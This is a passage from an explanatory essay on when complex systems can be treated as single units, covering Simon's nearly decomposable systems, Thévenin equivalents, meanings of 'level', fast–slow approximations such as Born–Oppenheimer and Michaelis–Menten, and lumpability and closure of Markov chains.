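# When can a complex system be treated as a single unit? Levels of abstraction and coarse-grained explanation in science

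## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

Scientific models leave out most of what scientists know about the things they model. An astronomer who calculates the orbits of two stars gives each star a mass, a position and a velocity, and ignores the nuclear reactions and churning gas inside. A biologist can count dividing cells without following the proteins in any of them. Coarse-grained explanation accounts for what a system does using fewer distinctions than a more detailed description would make. Leaving out detail sometimes does no harm and sometimes ruins the prediction, and it is often hard to tell in advance which will happen.

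The economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, asked why a scientist has "a right to treat as elementary a subsystem that is in fact exceedingly complex". Simon defined a complex system, roughly, as one with many parts that interact in a nonsimple way, so that inferring the behaviour of the whole from the parts is not trivial. Astronomers treat a star, or even a galaxy, as elementary for some purposes. Biologists treat a cell, a protein molecule or an amino acid residue (a single link in a protein chain) as elementary, depending on the kind of research. Where to stop dividing is somewhat arbitrary, and it changes over time. Physicists had regarded atoms as elementary only a couple of generations before Simon wrote.

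Simon observed that scientists treat complex systems as single units all the time, and that careful ones "usually get away with it". A good answer to the question should also identify the cases where they won't. Simon's answer was that many systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that the links within their subsystems are much stronger than the links between subsystems. This covers many cases, but some systems that can be treated as units have strong links to their surroundings.

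### Units, interfaces and maps

A *unit* is a subsystem that a model represents as if it had no parts. Its *internals are the parts, and their states, that the model leaves out. The *interface* is the small set of variables through which the unit and the rest of the model affect each other. For a star in an orbit calculation, the interface is its mass, position and velocity. An astronomer studying how the same star warms a nearby planet has to add its brightness, so the interface depends on the question as well as on the star.

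A system can be described at a *fine level* or at a *coarse level*, which keeps fewer distinctions. A *coarse-graining map* is the rule that assigns a coarse state to each fine state. For a gas in a sealed vessel, the fine state lists three numbers for the position and three for the momentum of every molecule, or more than 10²⁴ numbers for an ordinary quantity of gas. The coarse state is a temperature, a pressure and a volume. The map can't be reversed, because an enormous number of fine states share the same temperature, pressure and volume.

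An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, as an experimenter does, whereas an observation only records it. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing its needle down by hand does not cause one. A coarse description can therefore forecast well and still mislead anyone who wants to intervene. In *Downward Causation and Levels* (2020), the philosopher James Woodward defines X as a cause of Y when some possible intervention on X goes with a regular change in Y.

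Coarse variables are a problem for this definition. Someone who heats a gas to 300 kelvin sets its temperature but does not choose among the arrangements of molecules that have that temperature. If those arrangements led to different pressures, "set the temperature to 300 kelvin" would be an ambiguous instruction with no definite result. Woodward therefore counts a coarse variable as a cause only if all, or almost all, of the fine states that share a given value have the same effect.

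### Averaging and black-boxing

There are two ways to build a coarse state, which Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2016) distinguish with a small example in *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*. Suppose a system has two parts, each of which is either 0 or 1. One map sends the states 00, 01 and 10 to "off" and 11 to "on". This is averaging, because the coarse state depends only on how many parts are 1. Another map sends 00 and 10 to "off" and 01 and 11 to "on", so the coarse state depends only on the second part. This cannot be averaging, because 01 and 10 have the same average but different coarse states.

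That second map is a small example of black-boxing, in which a modeller describes a unit by its inputs and outputs and hides whatever lies between. Marshall and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron. Signals arrive at synapses, pass through the cell body, and reach the axon hillock, where the outgoing impulse starts. These parts do different jobs, so an average over them would describe nothing of interest. The black-box description keeps only the incoming impulses and whether the neuron fires. Marshall and colleagues require that the hidden parts contribute causally to the output and that no part belong to two boxes. They use "coarse-graining" only for averaging, but both averaging and black-boxing assign coarse states to fine ones, so both count as coarse-graining maps in the wider sense. They also allow for mixtures of the two.

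Averaging and black-boxing can fail for different reasons. Averaging over gas molecules works because they are nearly interchangeable, and it fails when the identity or position of particular molecules matters. Black-boxing doesn't require the parts to be similar, but it fails when the system's internals retain an effect of past events that the chosen inputs and outputs miss. For example, a neuron that has just fired responds less readily to the same input than a rested one.

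### An exact case

Most units are approximations, which makes it hard to see exactly what the modeller has gained and lost. Thévenin's theorem, from electrical engineering, involves no approximation. Hermann von Helmholtz derived it in 1853 while trying to relate the electrical properties of animal tissue to the currents physiologists measured with instruments attached at two points. Don Johnson recounts in *Origins of the Equivalent Circuit Concept* that the French telegraph engineer Léon Charles Thévenin published it again in 1883, apparently unaware of Helmholtz's work.

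Thévenin's theorem applies to any network of resistors, voltage sources and current sources with two exposed terminals. An engineer can replace the network, however large, with one voltage source in series with one resistor. UMass' *Thevenin Equivalence*, part of an open textbook by David McLaughlin, explains that if each circuit sits in a closed box with only its terminals showing, no electrical measurement at the terminals can distinguish the two. Two measurements of the original network determine the replacement. The new source's voltage is the voltage across the terminals with nothing attached. The new resistance is that voltage divided by the current that flows when a plain wire joins the terminals.

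A box contains a 12 V source in series with a 6-ohm resistor, and a 3-ohm resistor connected across the box's two terminals. With nothing attached outside, the two resistors share the 12 V in proportion to their resistance, so the voltage across the terminals is 4 V. A wire across the terminals bypasses the 3-ohm resistor, so the current through the wire is 12/6 = 2 A. The circuit that can stand in for the box is therefore a 4 V source in series with a resistance of 4/2 = 2 ohms.

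A few lines of algebra show why this works for every load. Call the terminal voltage V and the current into the load I. The current through the 6-ohm resistor is (12 − V)/6. At the terminal it divides, with V/3 going through the 3-ohm resistor and I going to the load:

(12 − V)/6 = V/3 + I, which rearranges to V = 4 − 2I.

A 4 V source in series with a 2-ohm resistor has the same equation. The derivation doesn't depend on the load, so the match holds for a lamp, a motor or another network.

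We can check the stand-in with a 2-ohm load. In the real box, the load is in parallel with the 3-ohm resistor, and their combined resistance is 1.2 ohms. The source then drives 12/(6 + 1.2), or about 1.67 A, through the 6-ohm resistor. That resistor drops 10 V, which leaves 2 V at the terminals and puts 1 A through the load. With the stand-in, the load current is 4/(2 + 2), which is also 1 A.

The box and the load are strongly coupled here. The load takes 60% of the current from the source, and attaching it halves the terminal voltage. The two numbers are still enough to describe the box because the network is linear. The current through each resistor is proportional to the voltage across it, so the relation between V and I at the terminals is a straight line. Weak coupling is therefore one reason a system can be treated as a unit, but it isn't required.

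With the load disconnected, 1.33 A still flows around the loop through both resistors in the real box, which gives off 16 W of heat. The stand-in carries no current and gives off no heat. In 1926, Edward Norton of Bell Laboratories described another equivalent, a current source in parallel with a resistor. For this box it would be 2 A in parallel with 2 ohms, which also matches the real box at the terminals but gives off 8 W when idle. Anyone could tell the idle boxes apart by touch or with a compass, since the current circulating in two of them produces a magnetic field.

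The theorem still holds, because the interface consisted only of a voltage and a current, not heat. An engineer can use the stand-in without any loss to work out how brightly a lamp will glow, but not to work out whether the box will overheat. So it makes little sense to call a unit legitimate without saying which question it is meant to answer.

Real components add two more conditions. One is the range over which the description holds, because a real resistor follows its straight-line relation between voltage and current only within limits. The other is the tolerance for error. UMass models a car battery as a 12 V source behind 0.05 ohms, which replaces a good deal of chemistry with two numbers. Headlamps drawing 10 A receive 11.5 V. When the starter motor draws another 100 A, the voltage falls to 6.5 V and the lamps dim. For a device that draws 1 A, the internal resistance lowers the voltage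 by only 0.05 V, so most people would treat the battery as a constant 12 V source. But that simpler model can't explain why the headlamps dim. Treating a system as a unit is therefore legitimate for a stated question, tolerance and range of conditions.

### Four meanings of "level"

The fine and coarse levels defined above are just two descriptions of one system. Scientists and philosophers also use "level" in other ways, and they often shift between meanings within an argument.

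In one common use, levels are layers of parts and wholes. Hilary Putnam and Paul Oppenheim proposed a much-cited list in 1958: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things, and social groups. Things in each layer consist of things from the layer below. In another use, levels are scales of size or duration. Parts are smaller than the wholes they belong to, but otherwise ordering things by size need not match ordering them by parts and wholes. A sodium ion, for example, can be part of an elephant or of a glass of salt water, as the philosopher Angela Potochnik notes in *Our World Isn't Organized into Levels* (2021). Ordering by size can also differ from ordering by duration. In an old water system, a single soldered joint deforms very slowly, while the resulting failure of the whole network can be sudden.

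Neither ordering determines which details a model can leave out. Molecules contain both nucleons (protons and neutrons) and electrons. Chemists can ignore most of the interactions between the nucleons but, as Woodward points out, the electrical behaviour of the electrons is crucial to chemistry.

A third use of "level" refers to the grain of a description, or how much detail it keeps. A system of any size can be described in more or less detail. Robertson and Wilson (2024) note in *Levels of Explanation* that merely dropping a decimal place produces a new level of this kind, though nobody learns anything from it. A coarse-graining map therefore always exists, but it is hard to find a useful one.

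In *Vision* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr introduced another use of "level", now standard in cognitive science. He distinguished what a device computes and why, the representation and procedure it uses, and the material that carries out the procedure. A supermarket cash register adds because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and a refund cancels a purchase. Those constraints define addition. The register might represent prices as decimal numerals and add them starting with the rightmost digits and carrying. Wires and transistors or a child with a pencil could follow these same steps.

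All three of Marr's levels concern the same whole device, so moving from the sum to the transistors is not simply moving from a whole to its parts. Marr held that the levels constrain one another only loosely, and that some phenomena need explaining at only one or two of them. The physical mechanism mainly explains the afterimage people see after staring at a light bulb. Explaining why a drawing of a wire cube seems to flip between two orientations also requires an account of the two three-dimensional shapes that fit the lines. *Marr's three levels*, a later re-evaluation, argues that the scheme conflates a change in grain with a change in the contextual function under discussion.

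### Whether nature has levels at all

Some philosophers would rather drop the word "level". Eronen (2015), in *Levels of Organization*, argues that no single hierarchy of levels fits a microchip, a human brain, a neutron star and a glacier, and that it makes little sense to ask whether a brain is at a higher level than a glacier. Eronen thinks the concepts of scale and composition are enough. Eronen also doubts that scientists rely on the idea of levels as much as philosophers suppose. A search of ten years of *The Journal of Neuroscience* found the phrase "cellular level" in fewer than 3.5% of articles.

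Potochnik examines the candidate ways of ordering things into levels and finds that they produce nested groups rather than layers. In an ordering by composition, for example, a liver and a sodium ion are both parts of an elephant. If every part is one level below its whole, the liver and the ion are at the same level, and the ion changes level when it moves into a glass of water. If only some parts count as one level down, someone has to specify which, and a choice that works for an elephant will not work for an animal without organs.

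Woodward disagrees with the sceptics. *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism* (Woodward 2023) defines a level as a set of phenomena linked by stable generalisations that are relatively autonomous, meaning they can explain the phenomena with little information from elsewhere. Temperature, pressure and volume form a level in this sense, because the laws connecting them hold whatever the individual molecules are doing. What counts as a level depends on what needs explaining. For example, these three variables are not enough to explain how much heat a gas absorbs per degree, which also requires quantum mechanics.

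The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Woodward does not defend layers that run across all of nature, sees little merit in part-whole levels, and is willing to say "scale" instead. Potochnik has proposed something similar to Woodward's levels. *The Limitations of Hierarchical Organization* (Potochnik and McGill 2012) suggests looking for "quasi levels", ranges of scale in which one kind of cause dominates. The spread of species may be an example: chance matters most over a few metres, interactions between species over a kilometre or so, habitat over tens to hundreds of kilometres, and climate across a continent.

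Potochnik and Woodward still disagree about how often local behaviour is self-contained. Potochnik is struck by how regularly outside influences disturb behaviour that looks self-contained. Woodward expects more stability, but concedes that the right variables are hard to find and that some fields may not have any. On either view, Potochnik seems right that boundaries of this kind are a result of causal research and cannot replace it. A biologist who knows that cells come above molecules in a textbook diagram still has to find out whether a particular model can leave the molecules out.

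## Strong links inside, weak links between

One way to tell whether a model can omit a unit's internals is to compare the links inside the unit with those that cross its boundary. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, worked out how nearly decomposable systems change over time. Their result gave economists a justification for ignoring weak links when studying one part of an economy at a time.

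Simon later summed it up in two claims. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, each depends on the others only in aggregate, through something like an average over their parts. Given enough time, the weak links can still determine where the whole system ends up, but by then the fine detail inside each subsystem hardly matters to the others.

### Eight cubicles in three rooms

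Simon's example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates three rooms, A, B and C, and thin partitions divide the rooms into eight cubicles in all. The table gives Simon's figures for how readily heat flows between two cubicles, per degree of temperature difference. Pairs not listed exchange no heat directly.

| Where the link runs | Linked cubicles | Strength of each link |
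|---|---|---|
| Inside a room | A1 and A2, A2 and A3, B1 and B2, C1 and C2, C2 and C3 | 100 |
| Between A and B | A1 and B1, A3 and B2 | 2 |
| Between A and B | A2 and B1, A2 and B2 | 1 |
| Between B and C | B1 and C1, B2 and C3 | 2 |
| Between B and C | B1 and C2, B2 and C2 | 1 |

Simon described the outcome in words: temperatures even out within each room in several hours, and across the building in several days. The actual rates follow from the table if every cubicle has the same heat capacity. Let a link of 100 change a cubicle's temperature by one degree an hour for each degree of difference. Cubicle A1 exchanges heat with A2 and B1, so

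dA1/dt = 1.00 (A2 − A1) + 0.02 (B1 − A1).

These eight equations have seven patterns of temperature difference as solutions, each fading at its own rate. In the table's units, the five patterns inside rooms fade at rates from 102 to 302, and the two patterns between rooms fade at 2 and 8. The slowest-fading difference inside a room loses almost two thirds of its size in an hour, while the difference between A and C takes 50 hours to shrink by the same proportion.

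The room averages have simple equations of their own. Each cubicle in A has links to B that add up to 2, and each cubicle in B has links to A that add up to 3. The heat that flows from A to B therefore depends only on the two averages, however unevenly each room is heated. Writing a, b and c for the averages,

da/dt = 0.02 (b − a), db/dt = 0.03 (a − b) + 0.03 (c − b), dc/dt = 0.02 (b − c).

Suppose A's cubicles start at 30, 24 and 18 degrees, both of B's at 18, and all of C's at 12.

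| Hours | A1 minus the average of A (degrees) | Average of A minus average of C (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 12 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 11.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 9.8 |
| 50 | under 0.0001 | 4.4 |
| 150 | under 0.0001 | 0.6 |

After four hours, one thermometer per room is enough for most purposes. Three readings and three equations then predict all eight temperatures to within about 0.2 degrees, and almost all of the temperature difference between A and C remains. Reading the thermometers too early leads to larger errors. After one hour, A1 is 2.2 degrees above its room's average, and a forecast that starts from that reading puts the building's final temperature about 0.8 degrees too high.

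The averages obey an exact law only because the heat-exchange rates in Simon's example are evenly balanced. If all of A's heat exchange with B went through A1, A1 would stay cooler than A3 for as long as A was warmer than B. The difference between A1 and A3 would be about 0.35 degrees when the rooms were 6 degrees apart. One thermometer would still be accurate enough for most purposes, but the error would no longer disappear within hours.

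The separation between fast settling within rooms and slow settling across the building weakens gradually as the links between rooms get stronger. When every link between rooms is 15 times as strong, those links are 15 and 30, still well below the 100 inside rooms, but the difference between B and the other two rooms now fades as fast as the slowest difference within a room. At 50 times the original strength, A1 comes within 0.1 degrees of its room's average after about two and a half hours, and by then A and C are only about one degree apart. The rooms no longer settle long before the building does, so little change is left to predict from the three thermometers.

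### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem covers linear systems. *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks* (Yu, Delvenne and colleagues, 2020) restates it for a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its present state. The chain can be pictured as a walker who hops among many states that form groups, and who rarely crosses from one group to another. However strict the tolerance, two approximations meet it if crossings are rare enough. Up to some time T, a modeller can ignore crossings. After T, the chances of finding the walker in each state of a group keep nearly fixed proportions, so the modeller can predict the rest from a small table of rates between groups.

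The internal structure of the groups affects how low the crossing rate must be. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) related the error to the strongest coupling between groups and to how hard each group is to split further. A group that almost falls into two halves takes a long time to settle, so it must be more isolated from its surroundings to count as one unit.

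The same reasoning applies to groups of groups. Courtois (1971), in *On the Near-Complete-Decomposability of Networks of Queues and of Stochastic Models*, used it to analyse a computer shared by many users. Data moves quickly between the machine's main and secondary memory, while users' jobs come and go slowly. Courtois first worked out how the memory traffic settles for a fixed number of jobs, then used the results to model how the number of jobs changes over time. The coarse model showed that congestion could be stable or unstable, which helped explain when such a machine's performance collapses.

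Yu and colleagues see it as a weakness that the theorem needs one value of T to suit every group. Escaping from any group must take longer than settling down inside the slowest one, and they see little reason to expect this of a large, varied network. They instead score each group separately on how long a walker tends to stay inside and how thoroughly the walker mixes there before leaving. If both scores are high, a single state can stand in for the group, whatever the rest of the network is like.

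They tested this on a standard power-grid model made of three copies of a smaller grid joined by a few lines. When they replaced one copy with a single point, the simulated oscillations elsewhere stayed close to those of the full model. Replacing a comparable but arbitrarily chosen part produced large errors. This supports the local version, though the grid's three-part structure made it a fairly easy case.

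Nonlinear systems can fail more abruptly. Bousquet and Slotine (2015), in *A contraction based, singular perturbation approach to near-decomposability in complex systems*, modelled a building with two floors of two rooms each, in which heat flow is not proportional to the difference in temperature. Two thermostats are also swapped, so an air conditioner meant to equalise the temperatures of one room on each floor drives them apart. They proved that the simplified model stays close to the full one below a critical coupling between floors, provided the effect of each subsystem's starting state fades quickly enough. In simulations at half the critical value, the building behaved as expected. At 2.5 times that value it had several possible resting states, which the simplified model did not predict, and at five times it was often unstable.

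### Fast parts and slow parts

In Simon's building, weak links matter because they make some changes slow. Changes can also be slow for other reasons, and the same simplification then works even where the links are strong. Fast variables settle to values that depend on the slow ones, so a modeller can replace each fast variable with its settled value.

In a molecule, electrons and nuclei attract each other strongly, but even the lightest nucleus has more than 1,800 times the mass of an electron. In the Born–Oppenheimer approximation, a chemist holds the nuclei still in one arrangement, calculates the energy of the electrons, and repeats this for other arrangements. The results form an energy landscape that governs how the nuclei move. The electrons affect the nuclei only through this landscape, so the model of nuclear motion leaves out the electrons' own motion.

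The approximation can be very accurate. *Nonadiabatic corrections to the wave function and energy* (2007) gives 36,112.6 cm⁻¹ (a unit of energy used in spectroscopy) as the energy needed to pull a hydrogen molecule apart. Correcting for the way the electrons respond to moving nuclei adds 6.2 cm⁻¹, less than 0.02%. For deuterium, whose nuclei are about twice as heavy, the correction is only 2.9 cm⁻¹, as expected if slower nuclei make the approximation better. With further corrections for relativity and quantum electrodynamics, the theoretical value for hydrogen in *Nonadiabatic QED correction to the dissociation energy of the hydrogen molecule* (2018) agrees with experiment to about 0.0002 cm⁻¹.

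A large difference in mass does not guarantee that the approximation works. Electrons adjust quickly only when their possible energies are far apart. *The Jaynes-Cummings model and its descendants* (2022) points out that the approximation can fail at particular distances between nuclei where two of those energies nearly meet. The electrons can then switch from one energy landscape to another as the nuclei move, so no single landscape is enough. *The Role of Electron-Nuclear Coupling on Chemical and Physical Processes* (Mukherjee and Adhikari, 2026) reports that the approximation quite often fails when excited electronic states are involved, which matters for light absorption and for reactions that transfer charge.

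The region of failure can be very small. For nuclei that are vibrating only slightly, *Diagonalizing the Born-Oppenheimer Hamiltonian via Moyal Perturbation Theory* (2023) puts its size at roughly 0.03 atomic units, or about 3% of the radius of a hydrogen atom. The region grows with the square root of the nuclei's momentum, and if the nuclei moved as fast as the electrons, the approximation would fail everywhere. So a molecule that is safe to simplify in one experiment may not be in another where its nuclei move faster.

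Enzymes raise a different difficulty, which is choosing the slow variable. An enzyme E binds a substrate S to form a complex C, which either falls apart again or releases a product P:

S + E ⇌ C → P + E.

Michaelis and Menten simplified this scheme in 1913 by assuming that binding and unbinding stay in balance. *The Michaelis–Menten Reaction at Low Substrate Concentrations* credits the version now in standard use to Briggs and Haldane, who assumed instead that enzyme is scarce. The amount of complex then quickly reaches a level at which it forms as fast as it disappears. With E₀ for the total enzyme, k₁ for the binding rate, k₋₁ for unbinding and k₂ for making product,

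k₁(E₀ − C)S = (k₋₁ + k₂)C, so C = E₀S/(Kₘ + S), where Kₘ = (k₋₁ + k₂)/k₁.

Product forms at the rate k₂C. The complex no longer needs an equation of its own, because the amount of free substrate determines it.

Kim and Tyson (2020) explain in *Misuse of the Michaelis–Menten rate law for protein interaction networks* that the approximation works when the total enzyme, E₀, is much smaller than S₀ + Kₘ, where S₀ is the total substrate and Kₘ is the Michaelis constant. They simulated a case with Kₘ = 1 and S₀ = 9. With one unit of enzyme, the formula gives 0.9 units of complex at the start, so most of the substrate remains free and the approximation is accurate. With ten units of enzyme, it gives nine units of complex. That would use up all the substrate, but the calculation treats all of it as free. In the simulation, the predicted amount of product was then very inaccurate.

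*Rigorous estimates for the quasi-steady state approximation of the Michaelis-Menten reaction mechanism* (2023) supports this condition by proving error estimates that shrink in proportion to E₀/(S₀ + Kₘ). Most metabolic reactions meet the condition because their substrates are typically about 1,000 times more abundant than the enzymes. Reactions between signalling proteins can fail to meet it because these proteins often act on others that are about as abundant as they are. Liver enzymes that break down drugs can also be too plentiful, yet Kim and Tyson report that about 60,000 publications have used the standard formula to predict how fast the liver clears drugs.

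Kim and Tyson recommend still treating the complex as fast but using total substrate, free plus bound, as the slow variable. Binding cannot change this total, which falls only as product forms. In the case with ten units of enzyme, the revised formula gives about 6.8 units of complex instead of nine, and its predictions follow the full model closely. The standard formula failed there because it used free substrate, a poor coarse variable, when a good one was available.

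*Accuracy versus Predominance* (Srivastava, Eilertsen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the standard formula can be accurate even when another simplification is as good or better. We can be sure the standard formula is best only if E₀ is also small compared with k₂/k₁, which is always less than Kₘ. In one of the paper's examples, E₀ is about 1% of Kₘ but equal to k₂/k₁, and it is unclear which simplification to prefer. The success of a coarse model therefore doesn't show that its assumptions are the reason it works.

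### Why evolved systems might be built this way

Simon admitted that very few conceivable systems would be nearly decomposable. To explain why so many real ones seem to be, he told a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of 1,000 parts and often have to put down their work to answer the phone. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces every time. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, combines those in tens, and combines the results in tens again, so an interruption undoes only a few parts' work.

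Suppose the chance of an interruption is 0.01 for each part added. Tempus then completes a watch in 44 of every million attempts, whereas Hora completes nine out of ten subassemblies. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch, but Tempus makes about 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly and loses about 20 times as much work per interruption. Simon combined these figures (20,000 × 20/111) and concluded that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long. An exact calculation gives about 2.3 million steps per watch for Tempus and 1,170 for Hora, so Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long.

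The argument that Simon drew from this has four steps:

1. Complex things form as parts come together bit by bit, and disturbances keep interrupting them.
2. An interruption scatters any assembly that has not yet reached a stable form.
3. Complex things therefore form much faster when there are stable intermediate forms along the way, and the results are hierarchical.
4. Most of the complex things we find should then be hierarchical, because those are the ones that have had time to form.

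No designer is needed, since stable forms last longer. Simon did not take the factor of 4,000 seriously as an estimate for biology, and it depends heavily on the rate of interruptions. If the chance of an interruption is 0.001 instead of 0.01, Tempus takes only about 1.5 times as long as Hora. With no interruptions, Tempus is slightly faster, because Hora also has to join subassemblies. The argument is therefore strong only where unfinished structures are fragile and disturbances are frequent.

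That may describe the formation of molecules from atoms, but it fits the later evolution of organisms less well. A harmful mutation doesn't send a species back to loose molecules, because the rest of the population still carries the earlier design. Simon recognised that reproduction preserves what evolution has already achieved, but the watchmaker calculation leaves this effect out.

Later computer experiments suggest other routes to modular structure, in which parts are densely linked within groups and sparsely linked between them. In *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs* (2005), Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved simulated circuits towards changing goals that always combined the same subgoals. These circuits became modular, while circuits evolved towards a fixed goal generally did not. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity* (2013), Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret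 and Hod Lipson found that simulated neural networks became modular even with a fixed goal if selection also penalised connections. Neither route depends on half-built structures falling apart, so these results weaken Simon's explanation of modular organisms, though they make such organisms less surprising. The fixed-goal circuits also show that evolution can produce working systems without clear modules.

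A system built from stable parts is not necessarily nearly decomposable. Hora's subassemblies hold together on the bench, but they could still affect one another strongly in the finished watch. Simon had a separate argument for near decomposability, which helps at least for chemistry. Atoms can form only a limited number of strong bonds, and once they have used these up inside a molecule, only weaker forces link that molecule to others. Covalent bonds within molecules typically have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, compared with about 10 for the hydrogen bonds that often act between molecules. Simon thought that people's limited time for conversation and friendship has a similar effect in societies, which seems plausible but is much less exact than counting bonds.

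Simon also questioned whether hierarchy is as common in nature as it appears. If some important complex systems are not hierarchical, they may largely "escape our observation and our understanding", because following all their interactions would exceed human memory and powers of calculation. Scientists would then find hierarchy in the systems they managed to understand, even if it were rare in nature. Simon thought that evolution's tendency to produce hierarchy was "at least half the truth", but he did not try to settle the question. Computers have since made it easier to test, because a researcher with a full map of a system's links can look for groups without assuming that every part belongs to one. When Yu and colleagues analysed a network of word associations this way, they found that some words belonged to several groups and others to none.

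## When a summary predicts its own future

The room averages in Simon's building have their own equations, so a modeller can predict them without following the eight cubicles. This property is called closure. A coarse description is closed if its past predicts its future as well as the fine description's past does. When a closed description has its own rule, letting the fine description evolve and then summarising it gives the same answer as summarising first and letting the summary evolve. In the building, averaging the solution of the eight equations gives exactly the same result as solving the three equations for the averages.

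Weak links can bring a system close to closure, but closure doesn't require them.

### Grouping the states of a random process

For a Markov chain, whose next step depends only on its present state, closure has a precise test. Suppose a modeller sorts the states into groups and records only which group the chain is in. The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell worked out when this record is also a Markov chain. As Chakraborty (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, explains, the total chance of moving from a state x into a group B must be the same for every x in a group A:

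Σ p(x → y), summed over all y in B, is equal for all x in A.

If this condition holds for every pair of groups, the chain is lumpable, and the grouped record is memoryless whatever the starting state. If not, the record has memory for at least some starting conditions. The evenly balanced links in Simon's building meet the same condition.

In *Edge-based mean-field approximation of dynamics on networks via approximate lumping*, Timár, Ward and Simon (2026) write the condition for continuous-time chains as QC = Cq. Q contains the rates between fine states, q contains the rates between groups, and C records which state belongs to which group. The equation means that evolving the fine states and then summarising them (QC) gives the same result as summarising them first and then evolving the groups (Cq).

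The smallest interesting case has three states, a, b and c, with a and b grouped together. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) show in *Software in the natural world* that closure then requires only that a and b have the same chance of moving to c. If both chances are 0.1, the chance of leaving the group is 0.1 however often the chain switches between a and b, so the group is a valid unit.

Now let b move to c with chance 0.5 while a still moves with chance 0.1. If w is the probability that the chain is in b, given that it is in the group, the chance of leaving is

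0.1(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.1 + 0.4w.

This can be anything from 0.1 to 0.5, and the coarse description leaves out w, which determines the answer.

The hidden mix also changes with time. Suppose the chain never moves directly between a and b, and is equally likely to enter the group at either. If it enters at b, it soon leaves, so the longer it has stayed in the group, the more likely it is to be in a.

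| Steps since entering the group | Probability of being in b | Chance of leaving at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.10 |

Someone who sees only the groups can improve the forecast by counting steps. They still can't match someone who sees whether the chain is in a or b, so the description is not closed.

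Sometimes the coarse past makes up for all the missing detail. Rosas and colleagues give the example of a system that cycles through a, b, c and d in order. If a and b count as A, and c and d as B, the record runs AABBAABB. The last two letters always determine the next one, even though a single A doesn't. This description is closed, although the chain is not lumpable.

### The cost of approximate closure

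Most groupings fail the exact test, so it helps to know by how much. Alves, Saporito and Carvalho (2024), in *On the lumpability of tree-valued Markov chains*, measure this with the lumping error, which compares the total probabilities that two states in the same group will move into a given group. A chain is ε-lumpable if these probabilities never differ by more than ε. If a and b leave their group with probabilities 0.1 and 0.5, ε is 0.4.

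Alves and colleagues study random processes that move between possible family trees of species by cutting off a branch and reattaching it elsewhere. Biologists use such processes to estimate how species are related. Seven species have 10,395 possible trees but only 11 tree shapes, if we ignore which species is where. The process is exactly lumpable when trees are grouped by shape. But biologists usually check these simulations by tracking whether particular species form a branch of their own, and under that grouping the process is only approximately lumpable. In the test runs, the record of whether such a branch was present looked mostly memoryless, with some clear departures.

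A small error at each step need not ruin a long forecast. Suppose each step of the coarse rule misjudges the chance of any coarse outcome by at most δ. A Markov chain cannot magnify an error already present in the probabilities, so the total after t steps is at most tδ. The bound is better if the coarse chain gradually loses the effect of its starting point. If each step shrinks earlier errors by a factor of r or less, with r below 1, the total is at most

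δ + rδ + r²δ + … = δ/(1 − r).

For example, suppose a and b leave with chances 0.09 and 0.11, and the coarse rule uses 0.10 for both. Then δ is 0.01. If the chance of returning from c is 0.4, then r is 1 − 0.10 − 0.40 = 0.5, and the error never exceeds 0.02.

With a larger lumping error, the modeller has to choose which aspect of the system to get right. Timár and colleagues average the rates equally over the states in a group, which comes closest to satisfying QC = Cq in the least-squares sense. In the chain with chances 0.1 and 0.5, no single number gets everything right. The average, 0.3, is correct when the chain enters the group but three times too high ten steps later. It also gives an average stay of 3.3 steps instead of 6. A chance of 1/6 would give the right average stay, but would put the chance of staying more than 20 steps at 2.6% instead of 6.1%.

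If the chain switched between a and b much faster than it left the group, w would stabilize, so one number would be enough. Hilder, van Meurs and Sharma (2026), in *Non-equilibrium functional inequalities for finite Markov chains*, relate the accuracy of a reduced chain to how well the states mix within each group. Their error estimates do not require mixing to be much faster than movement between groups, though the problem is easier when mixing is that fast.

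A coarse rule can also work well for a long time and then fail completely. Chakraborty describes a model that Mark Kac introduced in 1956, in which black and white balls move around a ring. Suppose there are 1,000 balls, all black at first, and markers in 100 of the gaps between neighbouring places. At each step every ball moves one place clockwise and changes colour if it crosses a marker. The natural coarse rule assumes that a tenth of the balls of each colour cross a marker at each step, so the surplus of black balls shrinks by 20% per step, from 1,000 to about 12 after 20 steps.

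For most placements of the markers, that forecast is roughly right early on. After 1,000 steps, however, every ball has crossed all 100 markers. Each ball has changed colour an even number of times, so all the balls are black again. The coarse rule treats the balls' colours as unrelated to the positions of the markers, but each crossing creates a relation between them.

### When the past has to go back in

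A modeller can also correct a coarse description by adding terms for the effects of what it leaves out. The physicists Hazime Mori and Robert Zwanzig developed a general way to derive these terms. Chakraborty works through a model that Zwanzig published in 1973, in which a particle interacts with a large number of oscillators, like weights on springs. Solving for the oscillators and substituting the result into the particle's equation gives

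dp/dt = F(x) − ∫₀ᵗ K(t − s) p(s)/m ds + f(t).

Here p is the particle's momentum, m its mass, and F(x) the outside force at its present position x. The integral, or memory term, adds up the effects of the momentum at every earlier time s, weighted by K. The last term, f(t), depends on the oscillators' starting states. Nobody could measure so many of these, so physicists treat f(t) as random noise. The equation itself is exact. The hidden oscillators no longer appear as variables, but their effects remain in K and f.

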